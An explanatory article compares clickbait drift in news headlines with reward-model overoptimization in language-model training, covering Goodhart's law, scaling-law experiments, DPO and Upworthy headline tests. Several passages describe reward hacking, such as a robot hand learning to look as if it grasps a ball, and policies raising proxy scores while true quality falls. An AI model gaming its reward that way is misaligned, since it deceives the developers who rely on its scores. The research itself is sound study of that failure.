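# Does clickbait mirror reward-model overoptimization?

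## What are clickbait drift and reward-model overoptimization, and what is claimed about them?

Clickbait drift is the gradual shift of news headlines from informative to sensational under pressure for clicks. Reward-model overoptimization is a failure in training language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers train the language model to earn high scores from a second model, the reward model, which predicts what people would prefer. The answers improve at first, but past some point they get worse while the scores keep rising. In both cases someone maximizes a number that stands in for quality, but people disagree about how similar the two are beyond that.

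### Headlines and clicks

Zach Wahls, a student at the University of Iowa, spoke about having two mothers at a public forum in the state to oppose a measure against same-sex marriage. A video of the speech went online as "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family". HuffPost reported that the campaigning group MoveOn.org later retitled it "Two Lesbians Raised A Baby And This Is What They Got". The retitled video drew 17 million views, according to *When curiosity gaps backfire* (Aubin Le Quéré and Matias, 2025). Its success encouraged Eli Pariser of MoveOn to launch Upworthy, a publisher that became famous for such headlines.

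The speech was the same under both titles. The original title gives the speaker and the topic, while MoveOn's sets up a situation and holds back the outcome, which journalists call a curiosity gap. The 17 million views are weak evidence that MoveOn's wording attracted the viewers, because the video was already fairly popular when MoveOn found it and nobody showed the two titles to comparable audiences.

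Clickbait is a headline that attracts clicks by withholding information, exaggerating or teasing, and promises more than the article delivers. By that definition, the Wahls title is a borderline case because it teases heavily, but the speech arguably delivers what the title promises. Wasike (2026), in *SHOCKING! College professor reveals hidden secrets of news headlines. Can you guess?*, separates deceptive clickbait, where the story does not match the headline, from clickbait that only arouses curiosity. No single feature marks the style. Nickl, Moussaïd and Lorenz-Spreen (2025), in *The evolution of online news headlines*, describe typical clickbait as long and conversational, with words like "this" or "she" that refer to something the reader has not encountered yet. They contrast a telegraphic *Guardian* headline, "Shell's future in Nigeria in doubt", with an Upworthy headline about a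 librarian that ends "That Backfired For Her."

A click records that somebody chose to open an article, but not whether they read to the end, learned anything, or felt cheated. The absence of a click is just as hard to interpret. For *What clicks actually mean* (2018), researchers watched and questioned 56 people as they browsed the news, and found 30 distinct considerations behind clicking or not clicking. Some were practical and had little to do with interest, and the researchers concluded that not clicking does not measure a lack of interest.

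Newsrooms count clicks, usually as a click-through rate, the share of people shown a headline who click on it. To compare headlines, they commonly run A/B tests, which show different versions to randomly chosen readers. The Journalist's Resource describes an analysis of nearly 20,000 headlines that the *Washington Post* tested between March 2021 and December 2022.

Upworthy's system is the best documented, in *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021). Writers made several "packages" for one article, each a headline with an image. When a browser requested a page, the software picked one package at random, counted an impression, and counted a click if the reader chose it. An impression did not guarantee that anyone saw the headline, which was sometimes at the bottom of the page. Because the choice of package was random, a large enough difference in click-through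 rate has to come from the packages themselves. Editors watched the counts on a dashboard, stopped the test when they judged they had enough data, and usually published the winner. If they disliked the results, they could write new packages and test again.

*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed Upworthy headline tests in which the average click-through rate was only 1.39 percent. Teasing headlines did not always get more clicks. For a story about spoofers who had set up a fake agency to mock attitudes to immigrants, a headline that more or less explained the joke got 0.65 percent, while one that ended "I Laughed When I Saw Why" got 0.41 percent.

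### Training a language model on human preferences

Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, so reinforcement learning from human feedback turns people's choices between two answers into a training signal. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) used this method to train models to summarize Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) applied it to instructions of all kinds, and the three steps it described became the standard account of the method.

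The process begins with imitation. Hired labelers write good answers to sample prompts, and developers train an existing language model to produce answers like them. Labelers then compare several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and developers use those comparisons to train the reward model. In the version Stiennon and colleagues built, this is a copy of the imitation-trained model with an added layer that outputs one number, r. The difference between two answers' numbers gives the predicted chance that a labeler prefers answer A to answer B:

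P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being preferred. A response that scores one point higher than the other has about a 73 percent chance, and one that scores two points higher has about an 88 percent chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labelers' choices as probable as possible, by minimizing −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) averaged over the comparisons. Because this depends only on the difference between scores, the zero point is arbitrary.

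In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Labelers take no part in this step, for which Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts. The language model can therefore move towards kinds of answers that no labeler compared, and the reward model will still score them.

Developers commonly restrain this movement with a penalty. Stiennon and colleagues maximized

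R = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π₀ the model at the start of reinforcement learning and π the model under training. The fraction is how many times likelier the answer has become, and β sets how much that costs. Averaged over the answers the trained model now gives, the logarithm is the KL divergence, a measure in nats of how far the model's outputs have moved from where they began.

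A simpler method, best-of-n, leaves the language model unchanged. The model produces n candidate answers, and the developers keep the one with the highest reward-model score. Keeping the best of 1,000 amounts to a move of about 6 nats.

Reward now comes from AI judges and automatic checks, such as unit tests for code, as well as from human comparisons. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that all of these are imperfect stand-ins for what developers want.

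### Proxies, gold rewards and Goodhart's law

Such a stand-in is called a proxy, a measurable quantity that people optimize in place of the thing they want. The policy is whatever produces the outputs. The term comes from reinforcement learning and usually means a model, but it can also describe a newsroom that turns articles into headlines. Wang and colleagues call a reward misspecified when it fails to rank outputs in the order that the true objective would, so a score that is too high by the same amount for every output does no harm.

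To tell whether optimization has gone too far, an experimenter needs a measure of quality that the policy is not being trained to raise. Collecting enough human judgments for this is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human judges. They used it to label pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and optimized policies against the smaller models while tracking the large model's score, called the gold reward.

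Strictly, ground truth is a direct check of whether an output is good, independent of anyone's impression of it. For example, a reader can check some claims in a summary against the original post. Gao and colleagues use the term more loosely, for the gold model's output. That model learned from labelers' preferences, so it reproduces their impressions, including any mistaken ones.

Overoptimization is the stage at which raising the proxy score further lowers true quality. Lambert's *Over Optimization*, a chapter of a book on reinforcement learning from human feedback, distinguishes it from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task, whereas an overoptimized model earns higher scores on new prompts too, but those scores no longer reflect what users want.

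The general idea is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about British monetary policy. His own version, which Lambert quotes, was that a statistical pattern usually breaks down when someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The popular wording, which Gao and colleagues trace to a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin, is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

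### The two cases side by side

| Part | Language model | Newsroom |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The model that writes answers | The writers and editors who produce headlines |
| Proxy | The reward model's score | The click-through rate |
| True goal | Answers that serve the person who asked | Readers who get from the article what they came for |
| Optimizer | Reinforcement learning or best-of-n | A/B tests, editors' choices, imitation of headlines that did well |
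| Starting point | The model trained to imitate human answers | The headline styles in use before outlets tracked clicks |
| Distance moved | KL divergence, in nats | Change in style, with no agreed unit |

Some rows fit better than others. The two proxies differ in kind, since a reward model predicts a judgment, while a click-through rate measures how often real readers clicked the actual headline. The true goal is also less settled for a newsroom. A publisher that relies on advertising may want the page view itself, in which case the click is hardly a proxy. The comparison makes sense only if the goal is the reader's benefit, or something the publisher hopes to get from it, such as loyalty.

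Nickl and colleagues describe the optimization of headlines in newsrooms as cultural selection rather than the work of a single algorithm. Journalists may learn deliberately from test results, but headlines that do well also get seen more and so become models for other writers. A feature can spread this way even if nobody understands why it works. The process also has no clear starting point, because newspapers were choosing stories by the motto "if it bleeds, it leads" long before anyone counted clicks. According to Nickl and colleagues, the move online changed two things. Each article now competes for attention separately instead of selling as part of a whole issue, and outlets can measure how each one does.

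### Three claims of increasing strength

The comparison has been made before. Stiennon and colleagues named YouTube recommendations that promote clickbait as an example of what goes wrong when systems optimize rough proxies, and suggested that learning directly from human preferences might help. Yet the same paper reports that summaries got worse when the researchers optimized too hard against their own reward model. The two are also linked historically, because reward modelling grew out of earlier work on ranking, some of which trained search engines on click-through data.

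The weak claim is that clickbait drift and overoptimization are both instances of Goodhart's law. For headlines, this requires evidence that clicks were some guide to what readers valued before newsrooms chased them, and a worse guide afterwards. If clicks never had any connection with value, they were a bad measure all along. The claim does not require evidence that readers ended up worse off. In a toy case from Gao and colleagues, the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise. If quality and noise both follow bell curves of equal width, an output that scores two points above average is, on average, only one point better in quality. The score always overstates the gain, but picking higher scores still yields higher quality, however far the selection goes.

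The middle claim adds a downturn. It says that both cases follow the same curve, in which true quality rises, peaks and then falls while the proxy keeps climbing. To show this for headlines, researchers would need a measure of reader benefit that no newsroom was optimizing. They would have to compare it at several levels of pressure for clicks and find an early gain before the loss. A steady decline from the start would still reflect badly on clickbait, but it would not fit this curve. Comparing different years is a poor substitute for comparing levels of pressure, because platforms and audiences also changed over that time.

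A hump in the click-through rate itself would not count as overoptimization either. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias found one in Upworthy's tests, where very vague and very concrete headlines both got fewer clicks than those in between. This shows which headlines raise the proxy, but not what happens to readers as it rises.

The strong claim is that the two cases have the same mechanism, so the same remedies work. Whether they do depends on where the error occurs. A reward model can mispredict which answer labelers would choose. Labelers can also choose an answer that only looks like what they want, as when a robot hand trained on human feedback learned to appear to grasp a ball. Gao and colleagues studied only misprediction, because in their experiments the gold model's choice was correct by definition. Larger reward models and more comparisons helped there, but neither would do much about labelers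 who are fooled in the same way every time.

Evidence for the strong claim would therefore have to show that the fault in clickbait lies in the same place as the fault in overoptimization, and that a remedy for overoptimization also works for clickbait. The closest newsroom equivalent of collecting more comparisons is to test each headline on more readers. That makes the measured click-through rate more precise, and an experiment could test whether it also makes the headlines better for readers.

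## What curve appears when a language model is optimized against a reward model?

The proxy score keeps climbing, while the gold score rises quickly, flattens out and then falls. Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of this curve in 2022 and found two short formulas that fit it. Other researchers have since seen the same shape with other training methods and other kinds of reward. With some imperfect proxies, however, the gold score levels off without falling. Most of the experiments that did find a fall used another model to judge quality.

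### The experiment

Gao and colleagues used a reward model from Ouyang and colleagues with 6 billion parameters as their gold model. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and their count is a rough guide to its size. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimized a policy, usually one with 1.2 billion parameters, against each proxy by best-of-n or reinforcement learning. In nearly all the reinforcement learning runs, they set the KL penalty to zero, so the reward didn't penalize the policy for drifting.

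In the published results for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small proxy picked the correct answer, "A sponge", from 10 candidates. From 100, it picked an answer about a tornado. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score dropped from 0.48 to −0.34. From 30,000 candidates, the proxy picked a description of a pothole, and the gold score rose to 0.55. Results for single questions are this erratic, and the smooth curve appears only in averages over many of them. The gold model can also be wrong, since it scored the pothole above the sponge.

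The researchers used the KL divergence from the starting policy to measure how far they had optimized. For best-of-n, the number of candidates determines this divergence: KL = log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms. Ten candidates give 1.4 nats. For small changes to a policy, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so the researchers worked with its square root, d = √KL, which behaves more like an ordinary distance.

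### Two formulas and their peaks

Let R be the average gold score, measured from the starting policy's average. The fitted curves are

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

The coefficient α controls the early gain, and β controls how soon the curve turns down. (This β is not the penalty weight in the earlier training formula.) Both coefficients depend on the proxy, and the researchers fitted them separately for the two methods.

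The best-of-n curve is a parabola. Its slope is α − 2βd, which reaches zero at d = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β. The gain is gone at d = α/β, twice the distance of the peak. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve looks like this:

| d | KL (nats) | Candidates needed (n) | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0 |

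Choosing the best of six candidates already achieves three quarters of the maximum gain, and the gain doesn't fall back to that level until there are 22,000 candidates. A newsroom that tests a few headlines and keeps the winner does something similar with very few candidates.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d. The gain peaks where the slope is zero, at d = e^(α/β − 1), and its value there is β times d. With the same invented coefficients, the peak is at d = e³, or about 20, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 400 nats. The gain falls back to zero at d = e⁴, or about 55. The heights of these two example curves are not comparable, because real coefficients differ between the methods. Whatever the coefficients, the gain returns to zero at twice the peak distance under best-of-n and at e ≈ 2.7 times the peak distance under reinforcement learning.

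The best-of-n formula is better supported than the reinforcement learning formula. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the new results well. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so they think it probably fails for small d. They kept it because the alternatives they tried extrapolated worse or needed an extra coefficient.

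Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. Best-of-n only chooses among answers sampled from the starting policy, while each step of reinforcement learning changes the policy produced by the previous step. A given KL divergence therefore corresponds to different amounts of optimization in the two methods. When the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

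Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, the proxies barely beat chance at predicting which answer the gold model preferred. Using a larger policy made surprisingly little difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score and gained less than the smaller one, but it peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The KL penalty stopped the policy earlier along the same curve and didn't raise the gold score at any given KL divergence. The researchers warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

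### Why the curve bends

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways that optimizing a proxy can break its link with the goal.

In regressional Goodhart, anyone who picks the highest scores on a noisy measure picks some items because they are good and some because noise raised their scores. Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization reaches conditions in which the measure no longer tracks the goal as it did before. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. In causal Goodhart, somebody changes the measure without changing what it used to indicate, as when a teacher alters pupils' grades to raise them. Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with its own goals. The usual illustration is a story from colonial India, possibly a legend, in which people bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

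Answer length shows how the first three can look alike in a language model. Suppose a reward model has learned to score longer answers higher. Longer answers may be better only within the range of lengths that labelers compared, which is extremal Goodhart. Or informative answers may tend to be long, so padding an answer adds length but no information, which is causal Goodhart. Or length may be just a noisy sign of quality, so some of the chosen answers will be long by accident, which is regressional Goodhart.

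Gao and colleagues matched these types to the parts of their formulas. The proxy score rises roughly in a straight line with d, while the gold score starts with the gentler slope α, and they interpreted the difference between the two slopes as the amount of regressional Goodhart. They attributed β, the term that produces the downturn, mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which the policy moves towards answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. Causal effects would look much like regressional ones in their data. They expected no adversarial effects because they thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and they cautioned that the formulas might not hold for models that could. They ran no experiment that separated the types, so all of this is interpretation.

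They did prove that noise of the simplest kind cannot cause the downturn. In their toy case, with quality X and independent noise Z both following bell curves, the average quality of answers with proxy score c is

E[X] + (c − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

where E stands for an average and Var for a variance, the square of the typical spread. The last fraction is the slope, the quality gained for each extra point of proxy score. If the noise has three times the variance of quality, the slope is a quarter. More noise makes it flatter, but a ratio of positive numbers never becomes negative. Since the measured gold score did fall, either the noise was of another kind or something besides noise was at work.

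### When the error has a heavy tail

A reward model's error may instead have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are rare but much more common than in a bell curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a policy can then earn an arbitrarily high score while its answers are no better than the starting policy's, which they call catastrophic Goodhart. They also proved that if the error has a light tail and is independent of quality, loosening the KL penalty lets quality grow without limit.

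This happens because an enormous score then usually comes from an enormous error on an answer of ordinary quality. As the selection threshold rises, the average quality of the selected answers falls back to its starting level. It falls no further if the error is independent of quality, because a better answer is always at least as likely to pass the threshold as a worse one. The formulas of Gao and colleagues imply that the gold score would eventually fall below its starting point, which can happen only if the answers with the most inflated scores also tend to be worse.

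A KL penalty gives little protection when reward errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose one in a million of the original model's answers mistakenly scores 1,000, while typical scores are near zero. A policy that gives such answers one time in a thousand raises its average score by about 1, with a KL divergence from the original model of only about 0.006 nats. If even larger errors exist and are not too rare, the policy can raise its average further with even less divergence.

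Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found scores that resembled a bell curve. They also searched for strings of text with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring string they found in 1 percent of answers would raise the average score by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the original model. So catastrophic Goodhart probably doesn't explain why the curves bend for reward models like these. However, the reassuring result for light tails assumes that errors are independent of quality, and the researchers doubt that this holds for real errors.

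El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* by studying how the correlation between measure and goal changes under optimization. They prove that the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines whether further optimization is merely useless or harmful.

### Retraining the reward model

If the downturn comes from answers unlike those in the training data, the natural remedy is to collect comparisons of the policy's new answers and train a fresh reward model on them. Gao and colleagues worked out what their reinforcement learning formula implies for this. Suppose developers cover the distance d in k equal rounds and retrain before each one. Every round then brings a gain of (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the k rounds together bring

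R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

which is βd log k more than a single round would. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. The researchers expected it to fail once the rounds became very short. It also leaves the α part as it was, so retraining does nothing about regressional Goodhart.

The bonus seems too large. With k rounds, the new peak is k times as far out and k times as high, so four rounds would quadruple the best attainable gain.

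Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, found much smaller returns. They ran four rounds with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and far smaller proxies. In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond about 200 nats. Retraining prevented the collapse, especially when each new reward model was trained on the comparisons from all rounds so far. But the improvements shrank after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

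This was not an exact test of the formula, because in the most reliable version Wolf and colleagues reset the policy to its starting point before each round, so the distances did not accumulate. When they let it continue from where it stopped, it overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered. Fresh comparisons evidently help most if the policy has not already overoptimized.

### The same hump with other methods

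Many developers now skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model itself on the comparisons so that preferred answers become more likely relative to rejected ones. An answer's implied score is proportional to the logarithm of how many times more likely training has made it, so the policy and its proxy are the same network.

That does not prevent overoptimization. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. GPT-4 chose between each model's summary and the one in the dataset. As the researchers allowed more divergence, the share of comparisons the models won rose and then fell. With loose limits on divergence, the models often did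 best after training on only a quarter of the data. The largest model showed little or no decline under IPO.

The reinforcement learning formula and a parabola in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, both fitted these win rates well. The experiment therefore supports a rise and then a fall in win rate as d increases, but does not show which equation describes the curve.

Rafailov and colleagues explain the decline with a small example. Suppose there are three possible answers and the data contain two comparisons between the first and second, with each winning once. The training objective requires only that those two become equally likely. A model that gives each of them half the time satisfies it, but so does a model that almost always gives the third answer, which nobody compared with anything. With real language, the uncompared answers far outnumber the compared ones, so probability can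 shift to answers the data contain no information about.

The hump also appears when the reward comes from a rubric, a checklist of criteria for grading an answer. In a medical experiment from *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the training score and the gold score, which came from a separate test, rose together for about 240 steps. The gold score then peaked at 31.2 percent and declined, while the training score kept rising to 72 percent. In a parallel experiment on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

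An imperfect proxy does not by itself force true quality to rise and then fall, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which best-of-n must eventually lower true quality, but its analysis also allows for steady improvement, immediate decline, and a decline followed by a recovery. According to *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026), best-of-n keeps improving on problems with checkable answers if correct answers dominate the highest scores, even when the scores as a whole have a heavy tail.

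For the middle claim about clickbait, showing that clicks are an imperfect measure would therefore not be enough. Whether what readers get from headlines rises and then falls depends on which headlines the errors favour.

### How far the data allow optimization to go

Developers who want to stop before the peak need to know where it is. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, relate the achievable gain to the number of comparisons, M, and the amount of divergence allowed, K. They conclude that it grows roughly as

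√(min{log M, K})

so whichever of log M and K is smaller sets the limit. Collecting more data is of little use if the policy may hardly move, and letting it move further is of little use if the data are scarce. The best budget therefore grows with log M, which is very slowly.

Their proof treats the quality of each possible answer as a random draw from a bell curve with spread σ. A policy that chooses without any information about quality gets the average, and a standard inequality shows that a policy K nats away can improve on that by at most σ√(2K). The amount of data sets a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and they give no information about any other answer, whose expected quality is therefore average. At best, the policy picks the best answer in the data, and the highest of 2M draws from a bell curve lies about σ√(2 log 2M) above the average. The full result also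 allows for the fact that only some of those answers suit a given prompt. Both limits apply, so the smaller one caps the improvement. The researchers then construct a case that comes within a constant factor of that cap.

Aouad and colleagues used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They recorded the highest gold score that each proxy reached under best-of-n, with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy and error-free labels, a straight line in √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, accounted for 99.2 percent of the variation in that peak, and a line in log M accounted for 99.0 percent. When the researchers added random errors to the labels, log M fit slightly better for that proxy. √log M fit better for larger proxies. Returns diminish steeply in either case. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M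 by only 40 percent.

These fits describe only the height of the peak, so they neither confirm nor contradict the fall that Gao and colleagues measured beyond it.

The theory gives a curve that levels off. In the constructed case, the proxy is the best possible estimate of quality given the comparisons, so a policy's expected quality equals its expected proxy score, and loosening the limit on divergence cannot make the optimized policy worse. Quality falls only if the proxy is overconfident, giving high scores to unfamiliar answers that an ideal estimate would score near the average. This agrees with the view that extremal Goodhart is responsible for β.

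### What happens with human judges

All the fitted curves so far use a model as the judge. Direct human evidence for the fall is older and thinner. When Stiennon and colleagues optimized summaries harder and harder in 2020, labelers first liked them more and then less. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment that used human comparisons less directly. The researchers split a set of comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half and optimized against only one of the models. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains in that model's score stopped carrying over to the other's. But two reward models trained on similar data may well share mistakes, so this method could miss some of the damage.

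The most detailed recent work on human ratings covers only the very beginning of the curve. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, took summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated. They used one person's ratings as the proxy and the other raters' as the gold score, and gave more and more weight to the items that the first person rated highly. No model was under training, so the only thing that changed was the strength of selection. They proved that for gentle selection the gain is approximately

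A√KL + B × KL

This is the best-of-n formula with A in place of α and B in place of −β, but here the coefficients come from the ratings. A equals √2 times the correlation between proxy and gold, times the spread of the gold score. B depends on how good the items with extreme proxy scores are, and can be positive or negative.

The researchers estimated both coefficients from 30 percent of the items and predicted the gain on the rest. For the summaries, the gain at 0.10 nats averaged 0.215 rating points, and the typical prediction error was 0.017 with the second term and 0.031 without it. Correlation between proxy and gold therefore accounts for most of the early gain, and the second term is a small but useful correction.

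Choi and colleagues did not check the formula for best-of-n in general, and they state that a negative B means the gain is slowing, not that it will eventually fall. Their range ends at 0.10 nats, but even keeping the better of two candidates amounts to 0.19 nats. On the invented curve in the table, the gain at 0.10 nats is 0.29, less than a third of the way up to the peak.

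## Have headlines moved towards clickbait, and did clicks cause it?

News headlines have become more like clickbait since 2000. They are longer, more conversational and more negative, at respected newspapers as well as tabloids. The pursuit of clicks probably explains part of the change, but nobody has measured how much. The evidence that clicks are the cause is stronger for the negative tone than for the length.

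### Forty million headlines

Nickl and colleagues analysed about 40 million English-language headlines from two collections. The first holds about 9 million headlines published since 2000 by the *New York Times*, the *Guardian*, the *Times of India* and ABC News Australia. The second, the News on the Web corpus, holds about 30 million from news sites in 20 countries, starting in 2010. The researchers used Upworthy's headlines as a sample of clickbait and about 2.3 million scientific preprint titles as a sample of its opposite.

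Their software counted the words in each headline and checked for verbs, pronouns and question words such as "why". It also classified each headline as a full sentence or a noun phrase, such as "Earthquake in Myanmar", and its tone as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers then fitted a trend over time to each feature separately.

Headlines grew by about a quarter of a word per year, or five words over two decades. Verbs, pronouns, question words and negative headlines became more common. Positive headlines became rarer, as did noun phrases, which had made up about half of all *New York Times* headlines in 2000. Full sentences became more common in the four-outlet collection, but in the larger collection they increased only until 2018 and then declined. That decline may reflect a change in which sites the larger collection sampled, because full sentences clearly increased among the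 outlets it covered every year.

On many features, ordinary headlines were at first more like preprint titles and later more like Upworthy's headlines. Headlines changed in much the same way at outlets rated more and less reliable, though the researchers left out the least reliable outlets. Full-sentence and negative headlines increased most at right-leaning outlets. At the *New York Times*, the same trends appeared across sections, from world news to sport, so a shift in the mix of topics does not explain them.

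Nickl and colleagues note that the ABC dataset may contain text taken from web addresses instead of real headlines, because some early headlines no longer appear online and some later ones differ from those on the website. They also removed some cut-off headlines from the News on the Web corpus. That corpus samples some outlets heavily in one year and not at all in another, but the trends remained when they restricted it to outlets with at least 500 headlines every year.

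A more basic limitation is that all these features measure style. The researchers did not compare headlines with articles, so they could not tell whether headlines had begun to promise more than the articles delivered. They also had no direct measure of whether a headline withheld something. They briefly tried labelling this with language models, but the labels were too inconsistent to use.

### Anger, fear and negativity

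*Longitudinal analysis of sentiment and emotion in news media headlines* (Rozado, Hughes and Halberstadt, 2022) used language models to label the sentiment and emotion of 23 million headlines that 47 popular American outlets published between 2000 and 2019. Headlines became more negative throughout the period, and faster after 2010. The share expressing fear rose by 150 percent, anger by 104 percent, sadness by 54 percent and disgust by 29 percent, while the share of neutral headlines fell by 30 percent. Joy became more common until 2010 and then less so.

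The labels for individual headlines are unreliable. The sentiment model matched human labels on 75 percent of a test sample, close to the 80 percent agreement between human raters. The emotion model matched them on only 39 percent, compared with about 14 percent for random guessing, but human raters agreed with each other on only 36 percent. Averaging over many headlines removes much of this noise. In a simulation with the emotion model's error rates, 10,000 headlines a year were enough to recover the trends for every emotion except surprise, which the researchers dropped. The real data had at least 300,000 a year. However, averaging cannot correct a bias that changes over time, for example if newer slang makes the model label more headlines as angry.

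The data are also sparser for the early years, and some outlets did not exist in 2000. Rozado and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only the 18 outlets that had headlines for every year and found similar trends.

The headlines in this collection averaged 9.4 words, compared with about 15 in the Upworthy tests that Robertson and colleagues analysed. In length, ordinary American outlets' headlines were still far from Upworthy's style, but the average covers two decades and the later headlines were probably longer.

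### What won clicks at Upworthy

If clicks caused these trends, the features that spread should be ones that attract clicks. The Upworthy Research Archive, which holds 32,487 tests from January 2013 to April 2015, is the best place to check. *LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) reports that the tests recorded 538 million impressions and 8.2 million clicks. In one test, the headline "New York's Last Chance To Preserve Its Water Supply" got 15 clicks from 2,675 impressions. Another headline for the same article presented Yoko Ono as the only obstacle to "Catastrophic Gas Fracking" and got 34 clicks from 2,734 impressions, more than double the rate.

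The archive's creators first released a small part of the data. Researchers had to register their hypotheses before seeing the rest, so they could not search the full archive for a striking result and present it as a prediction.

Some of the tests may not have been properly randomized. A scholar noticed that packages in the same test had unequal numbers of impressions (Upworthy Research Archive, 2024). In a published correction, Matias and colleagues identified 7,004 tests from June 2013 to January 2014, 22 percent of the total, that this problem may have affected. According to the Upworthy Research Archive's *About the Archive*, the team checked six published studies with the researchers who wrote them and found no material effect on the results.

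Robertson and colleagues used 12,448 of the tests to study emotional words. In a headline of average length, each negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3 percent, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0 percent. These changes are relative, so one more negative word would raise the average rate of 1.39 percent to about 1.42 percent. Words associated with sadness raised the click-through rate, words associated with joy or fear lowered it, and words associated with anger had no clear effect.

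*Linguistic effects on news headline success* (Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues, 2023) compared 24,333 pairs of headlines for the same articles. Its statistical model has the same form as the reward model's formula for preferences. It gives each headline feature a weight, adds up the weighted differences between the two headlines, and converts the total into a probability of winning. "I" and related words had a weight of 0.24, so a headline with such a word would beat an otherwise similar one without it about 56 percent of the time. The weight was 0.22 for words like "she" and "his", 0.18 for negative words, and −0.15 for "we" and related words. Longer headlines had a small advantage. "You", positive words and ease of reading had no clear effect.

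All these features together predicted the winner only 54.4 percent of the time, and only 58.3 percent even among the pairs with the largest differences in clicks. Gligorić and colleagues point to tests at other news publishers that also suggest no single way of writing headlines makes much difference. *Reading dies in complexity* found that simpler wording won more clicks at both Upworthy and the *Washington Post*. At Upworthy, however, the correlation was only 0.022, so simplicity accounted for about 0.05 percent of the variation.

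Withholding information sometimes reduced clicks. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias scored headlines from 0 to 5 for concreteness, using people's ratings of individual words ("tomato" scores 5 and "idea" 1.62). Among 8,977 tests, the more concrete headlines tended to win in the roughly 9 percent of tests where headlines averaged below 2.58, and the vaguer ones tended to win in the roughly 51 percent where they averaged above 3.06. In the vaguest test, their model predicts a click-through rate of 0.91 percent for a relatively concrete headline and 0.86 percent for a relatively vague one. In the most concrete test, it predicts 1.06 percent for the more concrete headline and 1.17 percent for the vaguer one.

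This may explain why earlier experiments disagreed. Of the nine results Aubin Le Quéré and Matias collected, three favoured summaries over curiosity headlines, two favoured curiosity headlines, and four were inconclusive. It also suggests that pressure for clicks would make many headlines vaguer, but only up to a point. That point may differ for other publishers, since Upworthy's readers may have liked vague headlines more than most readers do.

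### Cultural selection

If cultural selection explains the trends, as Nickl and colleagues believe, the features that win clicks should have spread as writers imitated successful headlines. Several of them did:

| Feature | Change in ordinary headlines | Effect on clicks at Upworthy |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About a quarter of a word more per year | Small increase |
| Pronouns | More common | Increase for "I", "she" and "they", decrease for "we", unclear for "you" |
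| Negative tone | More common | Increase of 2.3 percent per negative word |
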